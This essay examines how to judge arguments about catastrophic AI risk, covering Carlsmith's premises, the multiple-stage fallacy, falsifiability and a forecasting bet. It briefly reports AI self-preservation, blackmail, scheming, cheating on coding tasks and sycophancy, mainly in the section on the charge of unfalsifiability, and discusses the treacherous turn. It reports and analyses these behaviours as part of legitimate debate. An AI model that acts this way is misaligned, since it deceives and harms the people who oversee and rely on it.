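*IABIED Book Review* treats the difficulty of alignment as the main question for policy. On its view, we should stop if alignment is extremely hard and go ahead if it is easy. Many people in this debate think the difficulty is somewhere in between, so they need to know how much measures short of a halt would help.

With eight billion people alive, even the three-point reduction in extinction risk in the top row would save 240 million lives on average. MacAskill's opponents could accept his figures and still want a halt, provided it would do less damage than that. Collier wrote that MIRI's chip policy would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that people who miss out on future gains are not becoming poorer, and that ordinary economic growth could continue. But a delay could also cause deaths if AI would have led to new medical treatments. Harms's side hopes to limit those deaths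 by exempting medical AI.

Few people have tried to estimate how much measures short of a halt would achieve. Greenblatt made a rough attempt, assuming that an AI company spent 5 percent of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover. He guessed that the chance of things going badly wrong by the time people handed safety research over to AIs was 70 percent if the company used those resources as he expected companies to, and 25 percent if it used them ideally. He called his modelling poor and later said that part of the higher figure was too pessimistic.

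Soares doubts that large amounts of work by weaker AIs would add up to a solution, or that humans could tell whether the work was on the right track. If he is right, the bottom row is closer to the truth. If Greenblatt is right, spending the same money better would cut the risk by about 45 percentage points, though the remaining 25 percent risk would still be a strong argument for stopping.

The estimate of the risk if nobody acts can also mislead. The blogger Harms was answering had put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent, by listing five things that might prevent it and multiplying the chances that each would fail. One of the five was a 60 percent chance that people would catch AIs behaving dangerously and shut them down, which Harms understood to include a worldwide ban. Without that safeguard, his own figures give a higher risk:

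0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 6.5 percent

Harms rightly objects to the reasoning "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low", where P(doom) means the probability of catastrophe. An estimate that is low because people will probably stop AI development is no reason to continue it.

Harms also says that ordinary readers would be wrong to finish the book as pessimistic as its authors, because one short book on such a controversial subject shouldn't leave anyone extremely confident. That is sensible, but it means most readers will have to decide whether to support a halt while thinking the risk is well below 90 percent. They would need a careful comparison between a halt and the alternatives, and both Shlegeris and MacAskill found the book's treatment of the alternatives inadequate.

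In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that whether to ask only for what politicians might accept is "a math problem". Asking for modest measures makes sense if they would help a great deal, but if they would hardly help, it is better to gamble on persuading people to do something that would work.

Suppose that campaigning for a halt meant giving up on lesser measures, and that a failed campaign left the risk unchanged. In the top row of the table, lesser measures remove six points of risk and a halt removes nine, so the campaign would need a two-in-three chance of success to be the better choice. In the bottom row, lesser measures remove five points and a halt removes 85, so a 6 percent chance would be enough. MacAskill's complaint that a halt is extremely unlikely is therefore a serious objection if his picture is right, but a much weaker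 one if MIRI's is.

People may not have to choose, however. Bensinger doubts that campaigning for regulation and chip monitoring interferes with other safety work, and he warns that calling a proposal unlikely can help make it so. Raemon thinks radical demands can help moderates, citing Malcolm X and Martin Luther King as an example. MacAskill's potential donor is evidence against this view.

Both sides could support the book's fallback of preparing now to stop later, since MacAskill also wants to be able to slow AI down, but they would still disagree about when to use that power. The case for an immediate halt assumes, among other things, that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Piper found that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly argue for this assumption. She writes that governments can't safely wait for proof if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she thought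 this was the weakest part of their case.

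## How to establish which version of an argument is in use

Bensinger found out that he had misread MacAskill because MacAskill was there to correct him. A reader who has only a book, a headline or an old essay usually can't ask the author, and has to work out from the text which claim the author is making. Five steps help:

1. Name the speaker and the date.
2. Quote the claim in the speaker's own words.
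3. State how confident the speaker is, and under what conditions.
4. List the premises, including any the speaker left unstated.
5. Find the weakest version of the claim that would still support what the speaker recommends.

The date matters because people change their minds and their jobs. Carlsmith first put the risk at 5 percent, then doubled his estimate within about a year. He has also left Open Philanthropy, where he wrote his report, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

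For the fourth step, it helps to identify each premise's type. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Evidence can settle a factual premise, but two people who define "catastrophe" differently may accept the same evidence and still disagree.

The last step is to identify the version of the claim that the recommendation depends on, which may be much weaker than the one in the headline. *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings about extreme AI risk as "fearmongering narratives", and argues that the bar for taking such a danger seriously should be low. Scientists who ask only that people take the danger seriously need to show that the risk isn't negligible, whereas dismissing it, as the editorial did, requires being almost sure that the risk is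 negligible.

Sometimes a recommendation depends on a weaker claim than the one the speaker made. A critic can then refute the speaker's claim without undermining the recommendation, although the speaker still has to answer for the stronger claim, as Shlegeris said of Yudkowsky and Soares. If the recommendation depends on a stronger claim than the speaker is willing to defend, it is no longer supported.

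### What a speaker is bound to defend

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe set out rules for tracking what people in a discussion commit themselves to by what they say, whatever they privately believe. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it if challenged. Conceding a claim, perhaps to see where an argument leads, creates no such obligation, though the other side may then use the claim as a premise. A sceptic who says, "Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030", doesn't have to prove that it will.

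People can also withdraw commitments. Walton and Krabbe describe a relaxed kind of discussion in which participants can do so fairly freely, but someone who gives up a premise must also give up any conclusion that rested on it alone, or find another argument for that conclusion.

A speaker withdraws a claim openly by identifying it, saying that it no longer stands, and saying what, if anything, replaces it. Collier did all three when she told Harms that her "load-bearing for everything" wording was inaccurate and replaced it with a narrower claim. In a motte-and-bailey, the speaker stops mentioning the bold claim but never withdraws it, so they can use it again later.

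Walton and Krabbe also allow for commitments that people have never stated and may not recognise until somebody questions them. These are the hardest premises to list, and a reader who supplies one should label it as a guess, because the speaker may reject it.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith's report reconstructs the argument in writing as six premises, which later allowed Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put them to superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares the results.

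| Premise, by 2070, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at work that confers it | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
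| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, though someone who saw only the totals might guess that they doubted AI would become powerful or thought alignment would be easy. They were less sure than he was that failures would do enormous damage, that people would then lose control for good, and that losing control would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last of these as largely an ethical question, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

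The full report also shows how uncertain Carlsmith is about his total. Using low and high figures for the premises, he got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He treats the total as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. He doesn't compare ways of reducing the risk, so anyone who cites him in support of a halt has to supply that comparison.

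His revision is less informative, because the notes he added in May 2022 give a new total but no new figures for the premises. A critic therefore can't tell which premise he had come to find more likely. It may have been premise 5, since he said in an exchange with Soares, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that he had been thinking of revising it. His reason was that in worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may often take over completely.

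Numbered premises make it easier for later writers to say which part of an argument their evidence concerns. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with a warning that the two sets are closely related but not identical.

### Whether many stages understate a risk

Soares thought Carlsmith's method gave far too low a number. The objection comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, whose main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through, gave each a 50 percent chance and put the total at 2 percent. Once Trump had got through four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

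Yudkowsky found three faults in multi-stage estimates of this kind. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, or can't imagine how much they would change their minds if those stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Someone who gives every premise a 50 percent chance gets 12.5 percent for three premises and about 1.6 percent for six. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and worried that the number mostly reflected the method. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version of the argument were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. With all six premises he got 69 percent, and he took the drop as a sign that the longer list had lowered even his own estimate.

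Carlsmith had written the three-premise version himself, in an appendix meant partly to guard against this problem, and it still gave him about 5 percent. He replied that some outcomes do require several things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and that the AI risk case had at least two or three separate parts, such as whether the technology will arrive, whether alignment will be hard and whether people will fail to cope.

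Soares suggested also listing what humanity needs in order to survive. For example, someone might list at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community, and give them chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Multiplying these makes survival look only 22.5 percent likely. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but answered that we might survive without all three. Conversely, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many separate routes to an outcome can make it look more likely than it is.

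Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen people "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), saying he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had gone well, as Yudkowsky recommends. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate each step between attracting a customer and making a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. He accepted that people find it hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and thought they should trust such estimates less for that reason.

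The superforecasters' overall figure was 1 percent, but multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives only about 0.2 percent. Medians needn't multiply exactly, so the method of multiplying premises may not account for the whole difference. Anyone who reaches a total this way should also estimate it directly and try to explain a large gap. Even people who distrust the total can use the list of premises to find where they disagree.

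### Grace's gaps and ten separate arguments

An argument can be reconstructed without numbers. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) states the case in three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; if they are, the futures they want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe; and if most of them have such goals, the future will very likely be bad. Grace then looks for gaps in the case, but she doesn't consider them refutations because somebody may be able to fill them.

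One gap concerns the word "goal-directed". An AI that always did whatever best served a single goal would have reason to control everything that could affect that goal, which makes her second step plausible. But companies might prefer systems that behave more like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts without wanting to run the world. Commercial pressure could produce many AIs that are goal-directed only in this weaker sense, and her second step wouldn't follow from that.

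Another gap concerns Yudkowsky's fragility of value. He imagined an AI that shares all our values except our dislike of boredom, and so repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI trained on photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. She expects an AI that learns values from many examples to make small errors, and nobody has shown that small errors would be disastrous. For each gap, she describes how the world might look if the gap were real, so both sides know what to watch for.

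Grace based her version on "countless conversations" and various reading, so it isn't any one person's argument. A critic who finds a flaw in it has learned something about a common argument, but hasn't shown that Bostrom or Yudkowsky made a mistake. She wrote the essay partly to prepare pages for her research group, AI Impacts, which later published a list of ten arguments.

| Argument | Main idea |
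|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will have goals that conflict with our welfare, and the ability to achieve them |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate us in the same way |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices |
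| Human non-alignment | AI will give some people the power to create a future others would find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work, so they are more likely to have unwanted effects |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify forms of competition that can leave everyone worse off |
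| Large impacts | Very large changes generally bring a higher chance of large risks |
| Expert opinion | Groups of relevant experts often give the danger a probability of 0.4 to 5 percent |

Only the first of the ten arguments has a stated premise about AI systems' own goals, so a critic who proved that AI will never develop harmful goals would still have to answer most of the others. As AI Impacts notes, the arguments often share evidence and describe the same scenarios, so they aren't ten independent reasons for alarm. Some also establish very little; the argument from large impacts, for instance, doesn't indicate how big the risk is.

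For eight of the ten arguments, AI Impacts names people who have discussed the argument favourably, and it lists Carlsmith under three. Nathan Young estimated an 80 percent chance that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time, and they may have thought another one stronger. One reader who is worried about AI commented that none of the ten explained that worry very well. Even a long list can miss the argument that persuaded someone, so it is no substitute for asking them.

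### Two attempts to locate a disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The worried group were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

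They looked for cruxes, which are questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
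| Chance that by 2100 AI outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The study makes some explanations for the disagreement less likely. The groups didn't disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, and the organisers found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The disagreement also didn't depend much on what would happen in the next few years. One of the strongest cruxes was whether independent testers would find AI capable of dangerous behaviour such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the organisers calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5 percent.

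The study didn't settle who was right, or exactly why the groups stayed so far apart. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Many participants who changed their estimates said the arguments they heard during the project weren't the reason. The groups were small, and the organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed.

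The closer agreement about the next 1,000 years needs careful quotation, because "severe harm" there includes large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. A proponent who reported that even sceptics give extinction a 30 percent chance would be replacing the claim the sceptics accepted with a bolder one.

Adversarial collaborations seldom convert participants in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent said it was complicated.

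The widely read forecast *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI automating AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, an equally prominent forecast by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In November 2025, the two groups tried to write down what they agreed on. Another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, talked to both sides and wrote a first draft, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, lists 11 points of agreement.

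The most important of these depend on the term "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon. They accepted a claim about what would follow if it did arrive by then, so a proponent can't quote them as agreeing that AI is about to transform the world.

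The statement showed that people with very different forecasts could support many of the same policies. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies developing much more powerful AI in secret. They also wanted independent audits and more transparency from AI companies.

They still disagreed about whether AI that automates its own development would improve explosively or run into limits outside the laboratory. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Test scores may not resolve it soon, since both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years but disagreed about how much that would prove. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone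 builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

The statement also shows why a title is a poor guide to confidence. Its three authors from the *AI 2027* side gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. They considered 2027 plausible but earlier than they expected, and all three had moved their dates later since publishing the scenario that April.

### When to improve an opponent's argument

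A charitable reader chooses the most reasonable interpretation of what someone wrote. This helps in finding out whether a conclusion is true, because refuting a weak version of an argument leaves the stronger version unanswered. But it is a bad way to decide what a person claimed, or whether their critics were fair, because the reader may end up defending an "iron man", a stronger argument than the one the person made.

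Soares openly improved an argument in his comments on Carlsmith. He said he would use his own concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition, and warned that the change might cause some of their apparent disagreement. Because Soares had announced the substitution, Carlsmith could object that the new concept excluded AI that acts as an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith wanted to leave open whether the systems people build will be aligned.

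Reading an argument charitably can also hide a mistake if the reader interprets each premise separately. Someone who gives each step of Grace's argument its most plausible reading may use the mild sense of "goal-directed" in the first step and the extreme sense in the second, which is the kind of equivocation Müller and Cannon complained about. The reader can avoid this by choosing one meaning and keeping it throughout.

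A summary can be generous in tone and still leave out something important. One commenter on the forecasting study compared the two sides' summaries of the worried group's position. The worried group's own summary began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The sceptics' summary left that point out. A sceptic who worked only from that summary could have improved every argument in it and still not answered the worried group's first point.

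The best way to check a summary of an argument is to ask the speaker to correct it. When that isn't possible, the reader can put the original words beside the summary and state any improvements. This keeps the reader from crediting the speaker with those improvements or blaming critics of the original words for not addressing them.

### A statement from July 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. It was describing the project's new essay, whose six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. The report's wording is a journalist's, so anyone who wants to hold the authors to a phrase should find it in the essay first. According to Axios, the authors say people can't prevent superintelligence but "can slow it down so the world is ready when it comes". They propose slowing research, forcing AI companies to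 be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

The article states without qualification both claims about what people can do, and its summary gives no probability of disaster. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the proposal on a forum for effective altruists, recall that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Those endings don't show how likely the group thinks disaster is, because publishing a scenario commits the group only to the claim that events could go that way.

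The case for the delay seems to need five premises. Rodriguez and Cox's description at least partly supports the first four, and the fifth is a guess at what the authors must assume.

1. Without intervention, superintelligence will arrive well before 2040, perhaps within a few years.
2. If it arrives that early, there is a serious risk of extinction or of a permanent concentration of power.
3. People would use the extra years to reduce that risk, by solving alignment and sharing power more widely.
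4. The United States and China can agree on a slowdown and verify that both are keeping to it.
5. The reduction in risk is worth the cost of waiting.

The weakest version of the argument that supports the delay doesn't require disaster to be likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could accept all five premises. The danger doesn't have to be extinction either, because someone who fears only the concentration of power could also support the delay.

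The call for transparency depends on much less than the delay does. Narayanan and Kapoor had already endorsed transparency in the joint statement, although they don't expect strong AGI soon and so have little reason to accept the first premise. Their endorsement therefore doesn't support the 2040 date. If the authors answered objections to the delay by saying that even their critics want transparency, then kept campaigning for 2040 with no new argument, they would be using a motte-and-bailey. A critic of the delay should challenge the first or fourth premise, since disproving near-certain extinction would not refute the proposal.

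## How to tell an honest revision from a retreat

Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight than MIRI once did on the danger of leaving out a human value, and Yudkowsky says his case doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. Yet they are as alarmed as ever. Depending on their sympathies, readers may think the two have refined their argument or that no evidence could change their minds.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

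In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett and colleagues take the unsympathetic view. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. They also write that whenever new evidence seemed to count against their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares answered that the theory had been compatible with it. Whether the pair reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were vague enough to fit anything, Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact".

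The essay asks for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, where people can check them. It doesn't demand a superintelligence that has already turned on its makers, which would be unreasonable. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train AI to seem friendly, so its friendliness is weak evidence of what it wants. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence.

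The book's online supplement does offer specific evidence on one page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots fed users' delusions. According to the supplement, this looks just like what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with helpfulness.

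Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are human, not alien, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They are right about those six, but the same page has a second list that fits their explanation less well. Conversations between models can turn into gibberish, and one Claude model kept walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them. Human motives aren't necessarily safe either, because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, a superintelligent person with selfish goals would be dangerous.

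Another reader rejected the demand for evidence from existing systems, arguing that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until an AI is capable enough to benefit from it, and that if a human can think up a way to deceive the people training an AI, a superhuman AI might do the same. An argument about future systems can be sound without present examples, but this one shows only that deception is possible. To justify putting the risk above 90 percent, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the alternatives are unlikely, and they can't do that just by describing a strategy an AI might use.

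### Evidence that counts in only one direction

The supplement is more vulnerable on good behaviour, because it treats misbehaviour as support for the theory and friendliness as "just not very much evidence". Some difference is fair. Companies train models to be pleasant, so we should expect pleasantness whatever is going on inside, and failures despite that training are more informative. The supplement therefore advises looking at how AIs behave in strange, high-pressure situations.

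Some of that behaviour has been good, however, as when certain Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful. Another page of the supplement, *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, answers that many flawed substitutes for harmlessness would lead a model to resist in the same way. A third page, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, answers that a model swaps easily between personas, so what matters is the machinery that picks the persona. Both replies could be correct. But if a model's good behaviour may be an act, so may its bad behaviour, and the supplement partly admits this when it says the models willing to kill had "at least acted out" that willingness.

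By citing the failures as evidence for their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares commit themselves to counting a clean test record against it, and the more confidently they predict misbehaviour, the more a clean record must count. Suppose their theory gives a 90 percent chance that a new model will misbehave badly somewhere in testing, and a rival theory gives 60 percent. Misbehaviour would then favour their theory by a factor of 1.5 (90 to 60), while good behaviour throughout would favour the rival by a factor of 4 (40 to 10).

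### Gardeners, comets and horoscopes

Philosophers worked on this problem long before it came up in disputes over AI. In *Theology & Falsification* (1950), Flew describes two explorers who find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but detect nobody. The believer decides that the gardener is invisible, then that he has no scent and can't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

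Flew used the phrase "death by a thousand qualifications" for a claim that is gradually qualified away. Each qualification may seem harmless, but after enough of them the claim no longer rules anything out. He proposed asking believers what would have to happen for them to give up the belief.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would clearly be false if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived, but that test comes too late to be useful. It would be more useful to know what a model could do this year that would lower their estimate, and the supplement's page on nice and obedient AIs doesn't include an example. One of MIRI's defenders did give one during the dispute over GPT-4, which was language models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

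In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that a test of this kind is too strict. Good scientists don't drop a theory just because a fact contradicts it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew it couldn't properly explain the motion of the moon. His followers protected the core of the theory by adjusting other assumptions, and Lakatos thought some of them would have been baffled if asked what would make them abandon the theory.

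Lakatos judged adjustments to a theory by what they lead to. In a progressive research programme, the theory predicts surprising new facts, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades later. In a degenerating programme, people invent explanations only to accommodate facts they already know. His example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that workers would grow poorer and, when living standards rose, devised a theory of imperialism to explain why. He thought young programmes deserve leniency, sometimes for decades. He also thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, provided one keeps the record public.

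By this standard, proponents have a mixed record. A LessWrong reader found several predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, including that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The last came true in November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But none had a date, so no failure could have refuted them. They also concern how powerful AI can become, not whether it will share our goals.

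Some people also credit MIRI with predicting that AI would exploit flaws in its instructions, but a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that researchers had already seen this in 1998, when a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away, went round in circles. Bensinger's 2013 slogan that the genie "knows, but doesn't care" is a better candidate for a successful prediction. The supplement reports that ChatGPT will tell you it is wrong to encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage them, though it allows that the model may instead have trouble accessing what it knows in a very long conversation.

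A chapter of Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011), which draws on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, examines how people protect beliefs from evidence. They use "immunising strategy" for an argument brought in from outside to shield a belief, and "defence mechanism" for protection that is part of the belief itself. Astrologers, for instance, make predictions vague enough for many different events to fulfil. Jehovah's Witnesses who had expected Christ to return in 1873–74 later said that he had come, but invisibly. Boudry calls this kind of change a deflationary revision and equates it with retreating to Shackel's motte. He also warns that scientists protect their theories too, often with no clear point at which this becomes pseudoscience.

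In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour can't count against the theory. This shields the theory from contrary evidence, but Bostrom described the idea in 2014, so it wasn't invented to explain away GPT-4's good behaviour. A theory shielded in this way can still be true, since real spies do behave like loyal employees. But an employer who suspects a spy needs evidence other than loyal behaviour, and proponents of the treacherous turn need other evidence too. They could look at how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being observed, or at what researchers find when they examine the models' internals.

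### Why a field changes its arguments

The arguments in a field can change without anyone retreating. In 2019, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described several shifts in his field over the previous decade. People talked less about AI rapidly improving itself and more about what would happen as hardware scaled up, and more of them expected a slow takeoff. Several had criticised the old reasons for thinking an advanced AI would pursue its goals insatiably.

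Ngo first wrote that keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it is a warning sign of motivated thinking. A participant in the early discussions thought this was unfair to the founders, because many of the supposedly new arguments had been present from the start with less emphasis. Ngo offered to rewrite the passage and gave three possible explanations for the shifts.

| Explanation | Does it count against the case? |
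|---|---|
| The founders still believe the original arguments, but newcomers disagreed with them and wrote new ones | Yes, weakly |
| Some of the founders changed their minds significantly | Yes, weakly |
| People misread the founders, or the founders stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others | No |

Ngo thought that none of these reflected badly on anyone and that no single one was likely to explain all the shifts. The other participant replied that even in an important field, some newcomers would disagree and some founders would change their minds, so only an unusual amount of this should worry us. Ngo answered that he had found more than he expected, which had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

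A shift in arguments is evidence against a case only to the extent that the shift would be more likely if the case were weak than if it were strong. People in young fields often change their arguments whether or not their conclusions are right, so the evidence is usually slight. Two people can reason this way about the same shift and still disagree about the case because they started with different views of it.

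A selection effect can also make a field look stubborn even if every member is honest. People who reject the old argument and find no replacement tend to leave, so those who remain always seem to have a new argument ready. For the same reason, agreement among the people still working on the problem is weak evidence that it is serious.

### What losing an argument should cost

An individual who gives up an argument can be more precise. Suppose someone starts out thinking that catastrophe has a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then meet an argument based on evidence that is six times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The rule for combining the two is simple:

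new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. Later the person finds the argument was mistaken and withdraws it, but also learns of a new argument with a strength of 3.

| Stage | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| With the old argument (× 6) | 6 : 4 | 60% |
| After withdrawing it | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| With the new argument (× 3) | 3 : 4 | 43% |

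Someone who swaps one argument for the other and stays at 60 percent should explain why. One good reason is that the old argument was only weakened. If it still has a strength of 2, the two arguments together multiply the odds by 6, which gives 60 percent again. Another is that the person thinks the new argument is stronger than 3. But they can't count an argument as new if it was already part of the reason they started at 20 percent.

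If the person gave up the old argument because it made a prediction that failed, the failure may itself be evidence against catastrophe, in which case 43 percent is too high. If the failure halves the odds, they fall to 1 to 8, and the new argument then raises them to 3 to 8, or about 27 percent.

Nobody can measure the strength of an argument about AI this exactly, but we can still use the arithmetic to decide what to ask. Garfinkel's estimate fell roughly tenfold when he stopped believing in the classic argument, as we would expect if he had relied on it. If someone gives up an argument and their estimate doesn't change at all, either they have found an equally strong replacement or their estimate never depended much on that argument.

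### A bet about the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano publicly tested part of their disagreement about how fast AI would progress. They each estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's estimate was 8 percent, and Yudkowsky's was more than 16 percent.

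In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano said in advance how he would change his mind if he lost. If an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit" of credit, meaning observers should double the odds they give his view over Christiano's. Christiano also said a loss might raise his own probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, so Yudkowsky won.

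Christiano handled his mistake about as well as anyone could. He first gave AI less than a 4 percent chance of winning gold at the International Math Olympiad, then raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs. The terms were ambiguous about the deadline, which he discussed on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The conversation had started with AI having the ability by the end of 2025, but he later settled on AI built before that summer's contest. The ambiguity didn't matter because AI won gold at the contest itself.

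Yudkowsky deserves credit too, though less than his supporters might think. Someone who had trusted him and Christiano equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this subject. But he took little risk. If AI had failed, that person's trust in Yudkowsky's view would have fallen only from 50 percent to about 48, because he had put the chance of failure at 84 percent and Christiano had put it at 92. One reader thought the bet would look much better if it concerned something Yudkowsky considered well over 50 percent likely. The result also concerns only the speed of AI progress, so citing it as evidence that AI will kill everyone would be "Motte, therefore Bailey".

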